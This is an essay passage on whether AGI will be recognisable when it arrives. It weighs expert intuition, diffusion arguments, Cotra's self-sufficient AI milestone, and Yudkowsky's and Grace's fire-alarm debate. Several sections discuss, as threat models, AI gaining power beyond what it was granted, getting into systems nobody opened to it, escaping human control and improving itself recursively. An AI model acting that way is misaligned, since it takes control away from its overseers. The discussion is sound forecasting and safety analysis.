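A study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit is even better evidence for the recognition view. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and found a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Anyone who insisted on a textbook definition would have done worse than the nurses. But the nurses had seen many sick infants, and the blood tests later showed whether they were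 right.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, partly by interviewing them, and felt that he knew each one and could predict how well they would do. Figures from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill, so confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. If an experienced researcher tries a new model and feels certain that it is AGI, that feeling is little evidence that it is, so we need to know how the researcher could have learned to recognise AGI.

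It is hard to see how anyone could have learned to recognise AGI from examples, since nobody has met a machine that everyone agrees is one. Wittgenstein suggested that we would explain the word "game" by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are games. Someone explaining "AGI" this way could describe people but no machines.

Researchers do have decades of practice with machines that are not AGI. A child who had seen a thousand cats but never a dog could tell that a dog was not a cat, without knowing that it was a dog. Klein points out that good experts often quickly notice when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. AI researchers might likewise be right that a new system is unlike anything before it. That would be worth knowing, but it is a different judgement from saying that the system is AGI.

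People who judge whether a model is AGI also lack clear feedback. A blood test can settle within a day or two whether a nurse was right about a suspected infection. Later events may show whether a model declared to be AGI can run a laboratory, but people with different definitions will draw different conclusions from the result. If AGI is an essentially contested concept, one whose proper use people will always dispute, they will never agree on whether the declaration was wrong.

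People do get feedback on narrower questions. A programmer who uses a model every day and guesses whether it can do a task often learns the same day if the guess was right. After a few months, the programmer may be very good at predicting what the model can do with code, but no better than anyone else at judging whether it is AGI. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions. Kahneman sees it as one source of overconfidence, because people who rightly trust their judgement on one task are just as confident on another.

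The condition about valid cues is harder to assess. A machine with general ability must behave differently from one without it, so some cues probably exist. But the connection between a cue and general ability has to be stable, and in AI it has not been. Machines became strong at chess without the broader ability that strong chess may indicate in a person.

### The pull of fluent talk

Most people form their first impression of a new model by talking to it. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen borrowed Stewart's phrase for OpenAI's o3 and advised readers to ask it lots of questions. People can learn a lot about a model through conversation, but it also invites a mistake that psychologists know well.

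Psychologists use the term *attribute substitution* for the habit of answering an easy question in place of a hard one. Kahneman and Klein illustrate it with a student called Julie, who is about to graduate and who read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. They have judged how precocious she was instead of the harder question of how good her grades are.

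The error has a simple mathematical form. If we measure both abilities in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line prediction is

predicted grades = *r* × early reading,

where *r* is the correlation between the two. Suppose that Julie's reading was 2 standard deviations above average and that *r* is 0.2, a figure invented for the example. Her grades should then be about 0.4 standard deviations above average, which is good but not remarkable. People who match her grades to her reading are behaving as if *r* were 1.

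Kahneman and Klein were not writing about AI, but people judging a machine could substitute an easier question in the same way. It is very hard to tell whether a machine is as capable as people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, so they might instead ask whether it talks like a capable person, which anyone can answer after ten minutes. The temptation is much older than modern language models. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could talk to it alone. Her request doesn't prove that she thought ELIZA understood her, but Weizenbaum was alarmed by how readily people confided in so simple a program.

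Substitution can also make people underrate a machine. When a person makes a silly mistake in arithmetic, we reasonably wonder what else they can't do. IEEE Spectrum expects machines to keep making mistakes as they advance, and people to keep citing those mistakes as proof that the machines are not really intelligent. Someone who rejects a system because of one absurd error is also answering an easy question instead of the hard one. First impressions may therefore be too generous or too harsh, and the observer can't tell which by feel.

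### Practice at judging people

The best reply to all this is that we have had lifelong practice at recognising general competence in other people. A head teacher can tell which new member of staff will cope with anything, without needing a definition of coping. If AGI means a machine roughly as capable as people, perhaps we only have to apply the same skill to machines.

There is something in this. Researchers who study expertise in the field often rely on colleagues to tell them who the experts are. If firefighters say that a fire would have spread less under one captain than under another, Kahneman and Klein accept this as a sensible way to identify the better captain. But they also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed professions whose experienced members performed poorly. The list includes personnel selectors and college admissions officers, whose whole job is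 to judge people. (It also includes court judges.)

These findings are compatible because the judges had different evidence. Firefighters have watched their captains at work and seen how the fires turned out. An admissions officer sees an application, perhaps meets the applicant once, and hears little about how the rejected candidates would have done. Someone judging an AI system on launch day has evidence much more like the admissions officer's. So if our skill at judging people carries over to machines, we should give more weight to someone who has relied on a system for months, on work whose results they could check, than to someone who has chatted with it for an evening.

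Even months of shared work provide limited evidence of ability, because we see a colleague do only a few things and assume the rest. If a new lawyer explains a difficult contract clearly, we assume without checking that she can also read a calendar, remember what she was told yesterday and notice when a task is beyond her. These assumptions usually hold because, in people, such abilities tend to go together.

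AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so the same few observations are much weaker evidence of their other abilities. An observer may be right about every task the machine performed and still be wrong about the ones it didn't. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who entered a skyscraper in which the structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters had learned their skills in buildings that failed in other ways. Someone who is very good at judging human talent is in a similar position when judging a machine.

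Observers could learn how a machine's abilities relate to one another, as they did with people. But developers release new models every few months, and a new training method can fix an old weakness or create a new one, so what observers learn about one model may not hold for the next.

People who trust their ability to recognise AGI would still benefit from writing down the features they judge by. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to say from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated how much weight that person gave to each score. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no extra medical knowledge, but they applied the weights more consistently than the clinicians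 did. A panel of AI researchers could get the same benefit by turning their impressions into a fixed list of features and applying it to every new system. However, the list would not correct a mistake they all shared, such as giving too much weight to fluent conversation.

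## The case that there is no threshold to see

A panel with a fixed list of features can identify the moment AGI arrives only if there is such a moment. Narayanan and Kapoor think there isn't. Their AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that a company's declaration of AGI, under any definition, would give businesses, policymakers and safety researchers no reason to change their plans. *At a glance*, their guide to their own work with entries up to August 2026, still lists the essay among those that set out their basic framework.

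Several other people also expect AGI to arrive without a clear threshold, if it arrives at all. Their reasons are quite different, and some are better than others.

### A bomb and a better chatbot

To explain why AGI would be less obvious than the atomic bomb, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a successor to o3, which could search the web and run code as part of its reasoning. The successor works the same way but is far more competent. It always finds the right page, and if someone asks it to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and beats any human. But it can't learn from experience. If one user helps it through a task with new software, the next user has to give it the same help again.

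They say this system is "arguably" an AGI because it could meet some definitions, but they expect it to fail badly at many real-world tasks. People who watched its release would see a better version of something they already had.

The example shows that a system could meet some definitions of AGI without much happening, but it doesn't rule out a clear case, because Narayanan and Kapoor chose a system with one large and obvious gap.

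### Why the effects would be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that firms would soon put AGI to work. People who expect its effects to be too large to miss rely on that assumption. A technology changes the economy only through *diffusion*, its spread into actual use. Someone has to turn the model into products, workers have to learn to use them, managers have to reorganise their firms, and lawmakers have to write new rules. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and it was remarkable for how long it lasted.

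In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) uses software engineering as an example. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for it when it breaks. AI speeds up the coding, which Narayanan estimates is only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, the whole job would still take two-thirds as long as before, so a team could get at most 50% more done, however good the coding model was.

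Narayanan also distinguishes capability from reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, in which case it would complete ten tasks in a row only about 3% of the time. His team found that over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

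Slow diffusion could hide even a sudden invention. Suppose that an AGI appears overnight and 1% of the economy adopts it at once. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve, taking twenty years to climb from 10% to 90%. If *a* is the share of the economy that has adopted it, that share grows each year by about

*k* × *a* × (1 − *a*),

where *k* is 0.22. Suppose also that full adoption makes output 30% higher. With these invented numbers, AGI adds less than 0.1 percentage points to economic growth in its first year. Its contribution peaks at about 1.4 points, some 21 years after the invention. Economists looking at the growth figures could not work out the date on which AGI arrived, although in this example there is one.

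### Capability and power

Some people expect a different threshold, a point at which AI becomes too capable for humans to control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this confuses *capability*, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, with *power*, the ability to change the environment. Their example is a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei starts with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems, but adds activities such as ordering materials and directing experiments. An AI can do the latter only if somebody gives it an account, a budget and permission. If its owners kept the same restrictions on it, a model could therefore suddenly become much more capable without becoming more powerful.

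This distinction is useful, but power doesn't depend only on what people choose to grant. A model that is good enough at finding security flaws might get into systems that nobody meant to open to it, and a model that saves a company enough money gives its managers a reason to drop human checks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that firms will have strong business reasons to keep AI under oversight, and that regulators should strengthen those reasons. If they are wrong about firms' incentives, there could be a point at which people lose control. But that point would depend on the safeguards as well as the model, so a careless company would reach it sooner than a careful one.

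### Why the label would come late

Narayanan and Kapoor think the AGI label can only be applied in retrospect, because when a company announces AGI, firms, regulators and users have not yet made the decisions that will determine its effects. They find fault with every family of definition. Testing a model alone in a laboratory to see whether it outperforms people at their jobs is, in their view, a "category error". They object to definitions based on a system's inner workings because engineers keep building machines that pass tests such as the Turing test without the humanlike understanding the tests were supposed to detect. AI may transform the economy while it still lacks some of a toddler's grasp of the world, so anyone waiting for a fully humanlike machine would miss the change. Developers also learn to beat benchmarks without making their systems more useful.

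This is a good argument that the word "AGI" is a poor guide to what will happen next, but a weaker one that there is no threshold to see. On the usual definition, whether a machine qualifies depends on the machine itself, so the answer could be clear on release day even if no firm ever used it. Narayanan and Kapoor call AGI unobservable because no clear capability threshold "has particular significance", but a threshold can be easy to see even if crossing it makes no difference.

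### Why they say recognition "has failed"

Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that trying to recognise AGI on sight has already failed and "will continue to fail". As evidence, they cite the launch of o3, when some people thought it was AGI and others saw a marginal improvement.

The cause, they guess, is that a model's abilities can be general, but making it useful takes separate work in each field, and some fields have much further to go than others. People asking whether a model is AGI may be thinking of different fields without realising it. A programmer might think of code, which the model writes well. Someone else might think of booking a trip, which is trivial for a person, but no company had released an AI agent that did it well when the essay appeared.

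In October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a pattern that fits this guess. He said coding dominated the revenue that AI companies earned from developers who build on their models, though he had expected a general technology to take a few tasks from consultants, a few from accountants, and so on. If he was right, programmers and accountants had very different evidence about the same systems.

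We could test the guess by asking people about one field at a time. If they are thinking of different fields, they should agree much more about whether a model can do most of a bookkeeper's work than about whether it is AGI. If they still disagree about bookkeeping, the guess is wrong or incomplete.

One launch is weak evidence for "will continue to fail". Someone who expects to recognise AGI can reply that o3 was at best a borderline case, and that people disagree about borderline cases of everything. Narayanan and Kapoor's own explanation suggests that the disagreement could end. If each field crosses the line at a different time, people will stop disagreeing when the last important one does, though that might be many years after the first.

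### A smooth curve

Altman expects the arrival of AGI to be hard to date because he expects steady progress. In Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024), his colleague Kevin Weil recalled that people used to imagine going to sleep in a world without AGI and waking up in one with it. Altman agreed that they no longer thought of it that way. He predicted a "smooth exponential" and said that "probably most people, looking back at history, won't agree" on when the milestone was reached. He cited the Turing test, which he had always considered a very clear milestone, but which he said went by in a fuzzy period without anyone caring.

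Two months later Altman added that AGI would come sooner than most people expected and matter less at first (McKay, *OpenAI's Altman*, 2024). By 2026 he was predicting that before the end of the year OpenAI would have a system he was willing to call AGI. That is consistent with his earlier view, since he can choose a date without expecting anyone else to accept it.

A quantity can rise smoothly and still cross a line at a particular moment, as the temperature of a warming bath does when it passes 30°C. AGI would be harder to date because people put the line in different places. Suppose AI ability rises by 10 points a year on some scale, and reasonable definitions of AGI set the line anywhere from 150 to 180 points. The arrival dates then span three years. If progress were three times as fast, they would span one. So the faster AI improves, the less the choice of definition affects the date,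 even if progress is smooth.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, told Patel that he had looked for AI in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP) and couldn't find it. He couldn't find computers or mobile phones either, though he thought they had been transformative. He pointed out that the first iPhone had no App Store, and that its later features spread so slowly that they blended into the same exponential curve as everything else. Karpathy expects AI to do the same and leave GDP growth at about 2% a year. He says we have been in an intelligence explosion for decades, because compilers and search engines also helped engineers to build the next generation of tools.

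The history is less smooth than Karpathy suggests. Growth in US output per hour roughly doubled for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel credited much of the initial rise to computers. This counts against Karpathy's claim that computers left no trace. But the rise came long after firms began buying computers, which supports the claim that growth figures are a bad way to date an invention.

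### Abilities that pull against each other

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that any single scale exists on which a machine could reach the human level. She told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of these interfere with each other.

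Gopnik's main example is a trade-off that computer scientists call explore–exploit. A person choosing a restaurant can return to a favourite or risk a bad meal somewhere new in the hope of finding a better place. UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* explains exploitation as the kind of intelligence we use to set a goal, plan and act. In an interview for Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast site, Gopnik argued that childhood is for exploration, so children have a different kind of intelligence from adults, not just less of it. In the Santa Fe Institute lecture *Transmission Versus Truth*, she added old age, which she links with caring for others and passing on culture.

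If Gopnik is right, engineers who make a machine better at one kind of thinking may make it worse at another, and it might never match people at everything at once. But people get around this trade-off by specialising in different kinds of thinking at different ages, and a company could combine several differently trained models in one system. There is also evidence that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. This is compatible with Gopnik's view because people could differ in overall ability and still face trade-offs as they grow up. Her argument makes it less likely that AGI would arrive at a clear threshold, but it doesn't rule out AGI.

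The journalist Gideon Lichfield drew a similar conclusion from evolution in an April 2025 commentary in the Taipei Times. He argued that human minds evolved to meet human needs, and that other animals have forms of intelligence that we lack. A spider can tell predators from prey by the vibrations of its web. Lichfield doubts that AGI exists at all, but argued that if it does, it won't be "a sharp threshold we cross". He imagined a model that could do almost any single cognitive task as well as a person but was useless in an office, where people have to weigh conflicting priorities and abandon failing plans.

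Lichfield's point about spiders is weaker than his point about offices, because we can use human ability as a standard without believing that humans can do everything.

In an exchange that Milan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andrew Conner compares AGI with an "artificial general machine" that someone might have imagined in the nineteenth century. Machines soon dug holes far better than people, but they still struggle to sew clothes. Conner thinks it is meaningless to ask when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks. Even so, he thinks AI could one day be better than nearly everyone at nearly everything, and that "we may not even notice the day" this becomes true. This position is more careful than saying there is no such thing as AGI, because it allows for a fact about whether AGI has arrived even if no event marks its arrival.

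### What the figures for 2026 can show

If diffusion is slow, large gains in AI ability should take a long time to appear in economic statistics. 2026 was a good test of this because models improved a great deal, with GPT-6 Astra almost saturating ARC-AGI-3. In November, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. The same month, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

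Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these figures, but we would also expect them if the models were much less useful than their test scores suggest. A new model can't change output per hour before people start to use it, however capable it is. The 2.1% also has many other causes, and we don't know what it would have been without AI.

Furman's 0.3% is even further from a measure of capability. It reflects the construction of data centres, and builders and chip makers get paid whether or not the models are any good. The figure is low partly because most of the money goes on imports, which don't add to US GDP. The spending depends on how much companies expect from AI, and they could be wrong.

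If AI were already doing most paid work across the economy, output per hour would have risen by far more than 2.1%. So if we read OpenAI's charter definition as a claim about the work AI actually does, no system had met it by the autumn of 2026. We can't tell from these statistics whether any system could do that work.

Narayanan relies on this difference. In his keynote, he agreed that AGI is already here if that means the economic potential already exists. In that sense, today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, as people gradually dealt with the obstacles to using them.

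### If the machine does the integrating

The best objection to the diffusion argument is that a real AGI, unlike past technologies, could do much of the work of fitting itself into a firm. People had to redesign factories for electric motors, for example. Patel made this objection to Karpathy. When a skilled, experienced immigrant arrives, he said, nobody has to work out how to integrate them into the economy, because they find a job or start a company. He thinks billions of AI workers could do the same, and points to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had decades of growth above 10% a year.

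In the earlier example, adoption took twenty years to climb from 10% to 90%. If AI workers cut this to four years and everything else stays the same, AGI's contribution to growth peaks at about 7 percentage points, a little over four years after the invention. People would not mistake an increase that large for an ordinary boom.

Karpathy replied that Patel was assuming "some discrete jump" with no historical precedent. He expects AI to do some things, fail at others and spread gradually. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, complained in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that this reply partly denied the premise of AGI. Mowshowitz has a point, because Patel had asked what would happen if a machine could fully replace a human worker, and Karpathy answered mostly by doubting that such a machine would suddenly appear. Karpathy may be right, but his doubt is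 a forecast about AI progress, and the history of the iPhone does little to support it.

How much time AI workers could save depends on what is causing the delay. They could build products, write training courses and reorganise a company's records, but they could not speed up a clinical trial in the same way. Narayanan notes that trials often take 10 to 15 years and need thousands of patients, and that some laws forbid useful applications of AI. AI might therefore take two years to spread through software and twenty to spread through medicine, so there would be several arrival dates instead of one.

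Patel also described how steady improvement in AI could have a sudden effect. Suppose AI does 90% of a job and a person has to do the rest. Each worker can then do ten times as much. At 99%, each can do a hundred times as much, and because nothing gets finished without them, their wages might rise. At 100%, the firm doesn't need them at all, so their wages could collapse. The last 1% is a small technical step, but it could matter more to the workers than everything before it. Patel was speculating, and firms might respond in other ways.

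Patel and Karpathy disagree about how large and fast the change will be, but neither expects people to see AGI arrive on a particular day. Patel thinks AI could raise growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did, when it went from about 0.2% a year to 2%, but says someone living in 1770 or 1870 would not have seen one crucial invention.

### Other milestones might be sharper

Even if AGI has no clear threshold, another milestone might. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes one that she hopes is easier to agree on, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This means AI systems, together with the robots, chip factories and power stations they depend on, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz for silicon and build new chip factories without human help. Cotra thinks such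 a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a real threshold here. Suppose each generation of machines can build an average of *R* replacements per machine before it wears out. After a hundred generations, the population falls to about 13% of its original size if *R* is 0.98, but grows to about seven times that size if *R* is 1.02. A small improvement that moves *R* from just below 1 to just above it changes the outcome from extinction to unlimited growth, much as a nuclear chain reaction either dies out or takes off.

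But a sharp threshold can still be hard to see. Nobody will remove every human to find out whether the machines survive. Cotra herself expects an "ambiguous period" in which AI does most of the research, robots are everywhere, and it isn't clear how replaceable the few remaining human workers are. The milestone would also come late. She said in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* that weaker versions, such as how many people a given population of AIs still needs, would probably be more useful to policymakers.

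Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one deliberately includes deployment, so Narayanan and Kapoor could object that slow diffusion will delay the milestone for decades. Cotra expects a delay of at most a couple of years within the AI industry once the abilities exist, because its companies are lightly regulated and already automating their own research as fast as they can. Diffusion may well be slow in hospitals but fast in the AI industry, which matters most for this milestone.

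Right after predicting a smooth exponential, Altman said that an AI better at research than the whole of OpenAI would feel like an important discontinuity, but added that it was probably still wrong to think of it that way. There are already signs of a speed-up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, mostly because of AI help with coding.

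Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, because research also depends on computing power, real-world data and researchers who don't all follow the same fashionable ideas. But in AI Snake Oil they admit they could be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement might bring "some discontinuities in impact" even if most industries adopted AI slowly. Narayanan repeated the exception in 2026, saying their framework holds "unless and until" something like this happens.

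He also warned that a company could announce recursive self-improvement and mean very little by it. At one extreme, a model suggests small changes to its own design and keeps those that score well on a test, which researchers have automated for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Only something close to the second would be likely to cause a sudden change, so outsiders would need to know what the system had done. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems that look for recursive self-improvement directly. They argue that a definition of AGI would not help, because a company could build an AGI that is nowhere near improving itself, or a self-improving system that is not an AGI.

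## The case that the threshold will be recognised too late

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no sign of approaching AGI would get people to act together. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks AGI is a threshold that matters enormously, but he expects most people, including most AI researchers, to keep thinking it is distant until somebody has built it.

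### Smoke in the room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let white smoke into the room through a vent. According to a social psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 75% of the people who sat alone reported the smoke within four minutes. When people sat in groups of three, only 12% of the groups reported it in that time. In five of the eight groups nobody ever reported it, even after smoke had filled the room. In another version, two of the three people were actors pretending not to care, and only 10% of the real participants reported the smoke.

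Someone reported the smoke in three of the eight groups of three. If each person had acted independently, with the same 75% chance of reporting it as a person alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual result is what we would expect if each person's chance had fallen to about 15%.

Psychologists call the usual explanation *pluralistic ignorance*. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, sees that they look calm too, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky mostly blames embarrassment. He can't remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a real fire, so he considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Yet people leave when an alarm sounds. He infers that an alarm mainly creates *common knowledge*. Everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody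 looks foolish for leaving.

Other research limits how far the smoke experiment applies. CNM's textbook describes a 2011 analysis of over 105 studies, which found that the presence of other people makes less difference when someone clearly needs help. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, in which bystanders usually did step in during real fights. These findings only slightly weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because he expects the signs of AGI to be unclear. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the students were strangers with a few minutes to react, whereas people have been arguing about AI in public for years.

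### Fifty years away

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one three years later. Yudkowsky thinks that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is a poor guide to when it will arrive. He does not conclude that a technology must be close whenever experts call it distant.

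People further from the work know even less. A technology arrives when the best-informed team can build it, even if the problem still seems as hard as ever to a researcher with average knowledge. Yudkowsky also argues that experts judge difficulty by their current tools. When he asked about this on Twitter, the most common answer was that one graduate student could now do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

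Two inventions are a small sample, and experts were too pessimistic about both. Experts have also been too optimistic, as when Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His mistake supports Yudkowsky's claim that experts are bad at predicting when inventions will arrive, but it gives no reason to expect AGI sooner than they say.

The nuclear case also shows that people can act before experts agree. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard had Albert Einstein sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about the chain reaction. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that October, three years before Fermi's reactor worked.

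Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes without breaking any. The other said that no system would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a system came closer to that score than expected but did not reach 80%.

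Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had no real model of progress. He argued that anyone who knows what will still be impossible in ten years should easily be able to name something that will still be impossible in two. But someone can be sure that AGI won't arrive within a given period without knowing which lesser abilities will.

### Why no milestone would be enough

When a machine does something impressive, people learn about the task as well as the machine. Yudkowsky thinks people mostly learned from Deep Blue's victory that a computer can play chess without general methods. He was more impressed by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the game Go in 2016, because its methods were more general. Sceptics could still reply that Go had turned out to be easier than expected. They can say this about any milestone, and they will often be right, because machines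 tend to succeed first at the tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated.

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory explainer, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving among the abilities people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. It says that machines have since achieved them, but that few people took this to mean AGI was close.

Leading scientists said they would believe AGI was near if they could see how to build it, if their own work stopped feeling difficult, or if a machine impressed them with its intelligence in conversation. Yudkowsky thinks all of these signs would come too late. Few people will see how to build AGI until it is nearly finished, and the best engineers' work will keep feeling difficult because companies pay them to work on whatever problems remain. A machine that seems truly intelligent in conversation might already be an AGI. He therefore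 predicts that there will be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI".

That prediction is compatible with knowing AGI when we see it. Everyone might recognise the first AGI on the day it appeared, even if they had never agreed beforehand that it was coming. Yudkowsky's argument is that recognition would come too late. If he is right, waiting for a clear sign is a bad plan even if the sign eventually comes.

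### Leaving without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. She tentatively accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that they are waiting for an alarm or need one.

Grace begins with real fire alarms, which often fail to get people moving. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths shop killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish or pay for their meals. Grace isn't sure how good the evidence for that explanation is, and much of her other evidence comes from social media, but she only needs to show that an alarm doesn't reliably solve the problem.

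She thinks alarms wake people who are asleep, give an authority a reason to order everyone out, and let a nervous person cite something other than their own fear. Most of these effects can happen by degrees. For example, someone worried about AI can mention a survey of researchers or a startling new model, which makes it slightly easier for the next person to admit that they are worried too.

Grace points out that people have taken precautions against other risks without a single signal. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that gases called CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, and several countries then banned some uses of them. A smaller group of scientists had been worried and investigating before the report. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few people and grew until scientists met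 at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions. Some of their colleagues still objected at the end.

These examples show that people can act without an agreed signal, but not that they will act quickly enough. Chemists first published the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer in 1974, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, until 1987. If AGI arrived within five years of the first serious signs, a response that took 13 years would be far too late. Grace also chose risks that people did something about. A list that included asbestos and leaded petrol, which stayed in use for decades after doctors raised the alarm, would have been less encouraging. She says the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

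Yudkowsky expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end, so he advised them to act despite the uncertainty. Grace, who expected the evidence and the conversation to keep changing, advised people to follow them and correct for the temptation to seem relaxed.

The conversation has changed a great deal since. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Brockman telling reporters, "I think we're there." Brockman has a commercial reason to say so, but it is hard to argue that talk of imminent AGI still makes people look foolish when the president of a leading AI company says it has already arrived. Grace was right about this much. However, people still don't agree about what to do, and a fire alarm gets people out of a building because they agree that they should leave.

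One software engineer's decision fits both accounts. In the forum post *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026), the engineer describes being told at work to stop writing code by hand, then seeing several striking AI results within weeks. These persuaded the engineer to put serious effort into AI safety and to announce it publicly, partly so that others might consider doing the same. Grace thinks concern spreads this way. But the engineer had first considered making that effort more than three years earlier, and still didn't expect a good shared signal.

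### Agreement after the fact

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would be late to agree that a machine had passed the Turing test by holding a conversation as a person would. He wrote that machines able to pass the test would "not arrive on a single day", because people would define it differently. Knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", would debunk the early claims. By the time there was a broad consensus, "the actual threshold will have long since been achieved". A reader of AI Snake Oil quoted the passage in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

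Recognition can come late even if nobody is biased. People with lenient definitions make the first claims, but there is no consensus until people with strict definitions agree. In the earlier example, the arrival dates under reasonable definitions span three years, so everyone agrees only at the end of that period.

But whether the consensus is late depends on the definition. Kurzweil refers to an "actual threshold" just after saying that definitions will vary, and someone with the strictest definition would say the consensus came exactly on time. It is late in a way that matters only if the machine can do something important before everyone agrees, such as take over people's jobs or escape their control. (Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the AGI label to come late, but because a system's effects depend on what people later do with it.)

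Debunkers may also be right about every early claim of AGI. Their record then makes them more confident, but they can't use it to identify the first true claim.

Kurzweil discussed another test, proposed by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, in which a machine has to pass for an expert in a scientific field. He thought this test might matter more than the Turing test, because machines with such skills could improve their own designs, and he expected machines to pass both at about the same time in some fields. If so, a machine could start helping to design its successor while people are still arguing about whether it has passed the Turing test.

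### Who sees it first

The "we" in "we will know it when we see it" could mean a company's engineers or the whole world, and the engineers see a new model first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described internal tests of Astra on 7 August, almost four weeks before the company released the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. By the time the public could try Astra, OpenAI had restarted a large training run for future versions.

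As long as a company has an unreleased model that is more capable than the public ones, people outside the company are judging the wrong system, even if the unreleased model is not an AGI. Someone could correctly say that the newest public model is not an AGI when an unreleased one already is. Outsiders will find out a few months late if companies release each model within a few months, but the delay can last indefinitely if companies keep their best models to themselves.

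Governments may not see the models before release either. Constantin reports that the US pre-release review of Astra was voluntary, and that the European Commission cannot use its powers to evaluate a model until it is on the market.

Even a public release may not show everything a model can do. OpenAI's published results for Astra's hacking abilities were obtained with special access for defensive security work, but Constantin reports that both released versions blocked the most advanced of those abilities. Ordinary users were therefore judging a more restricted system than the one OpenAI reported on.

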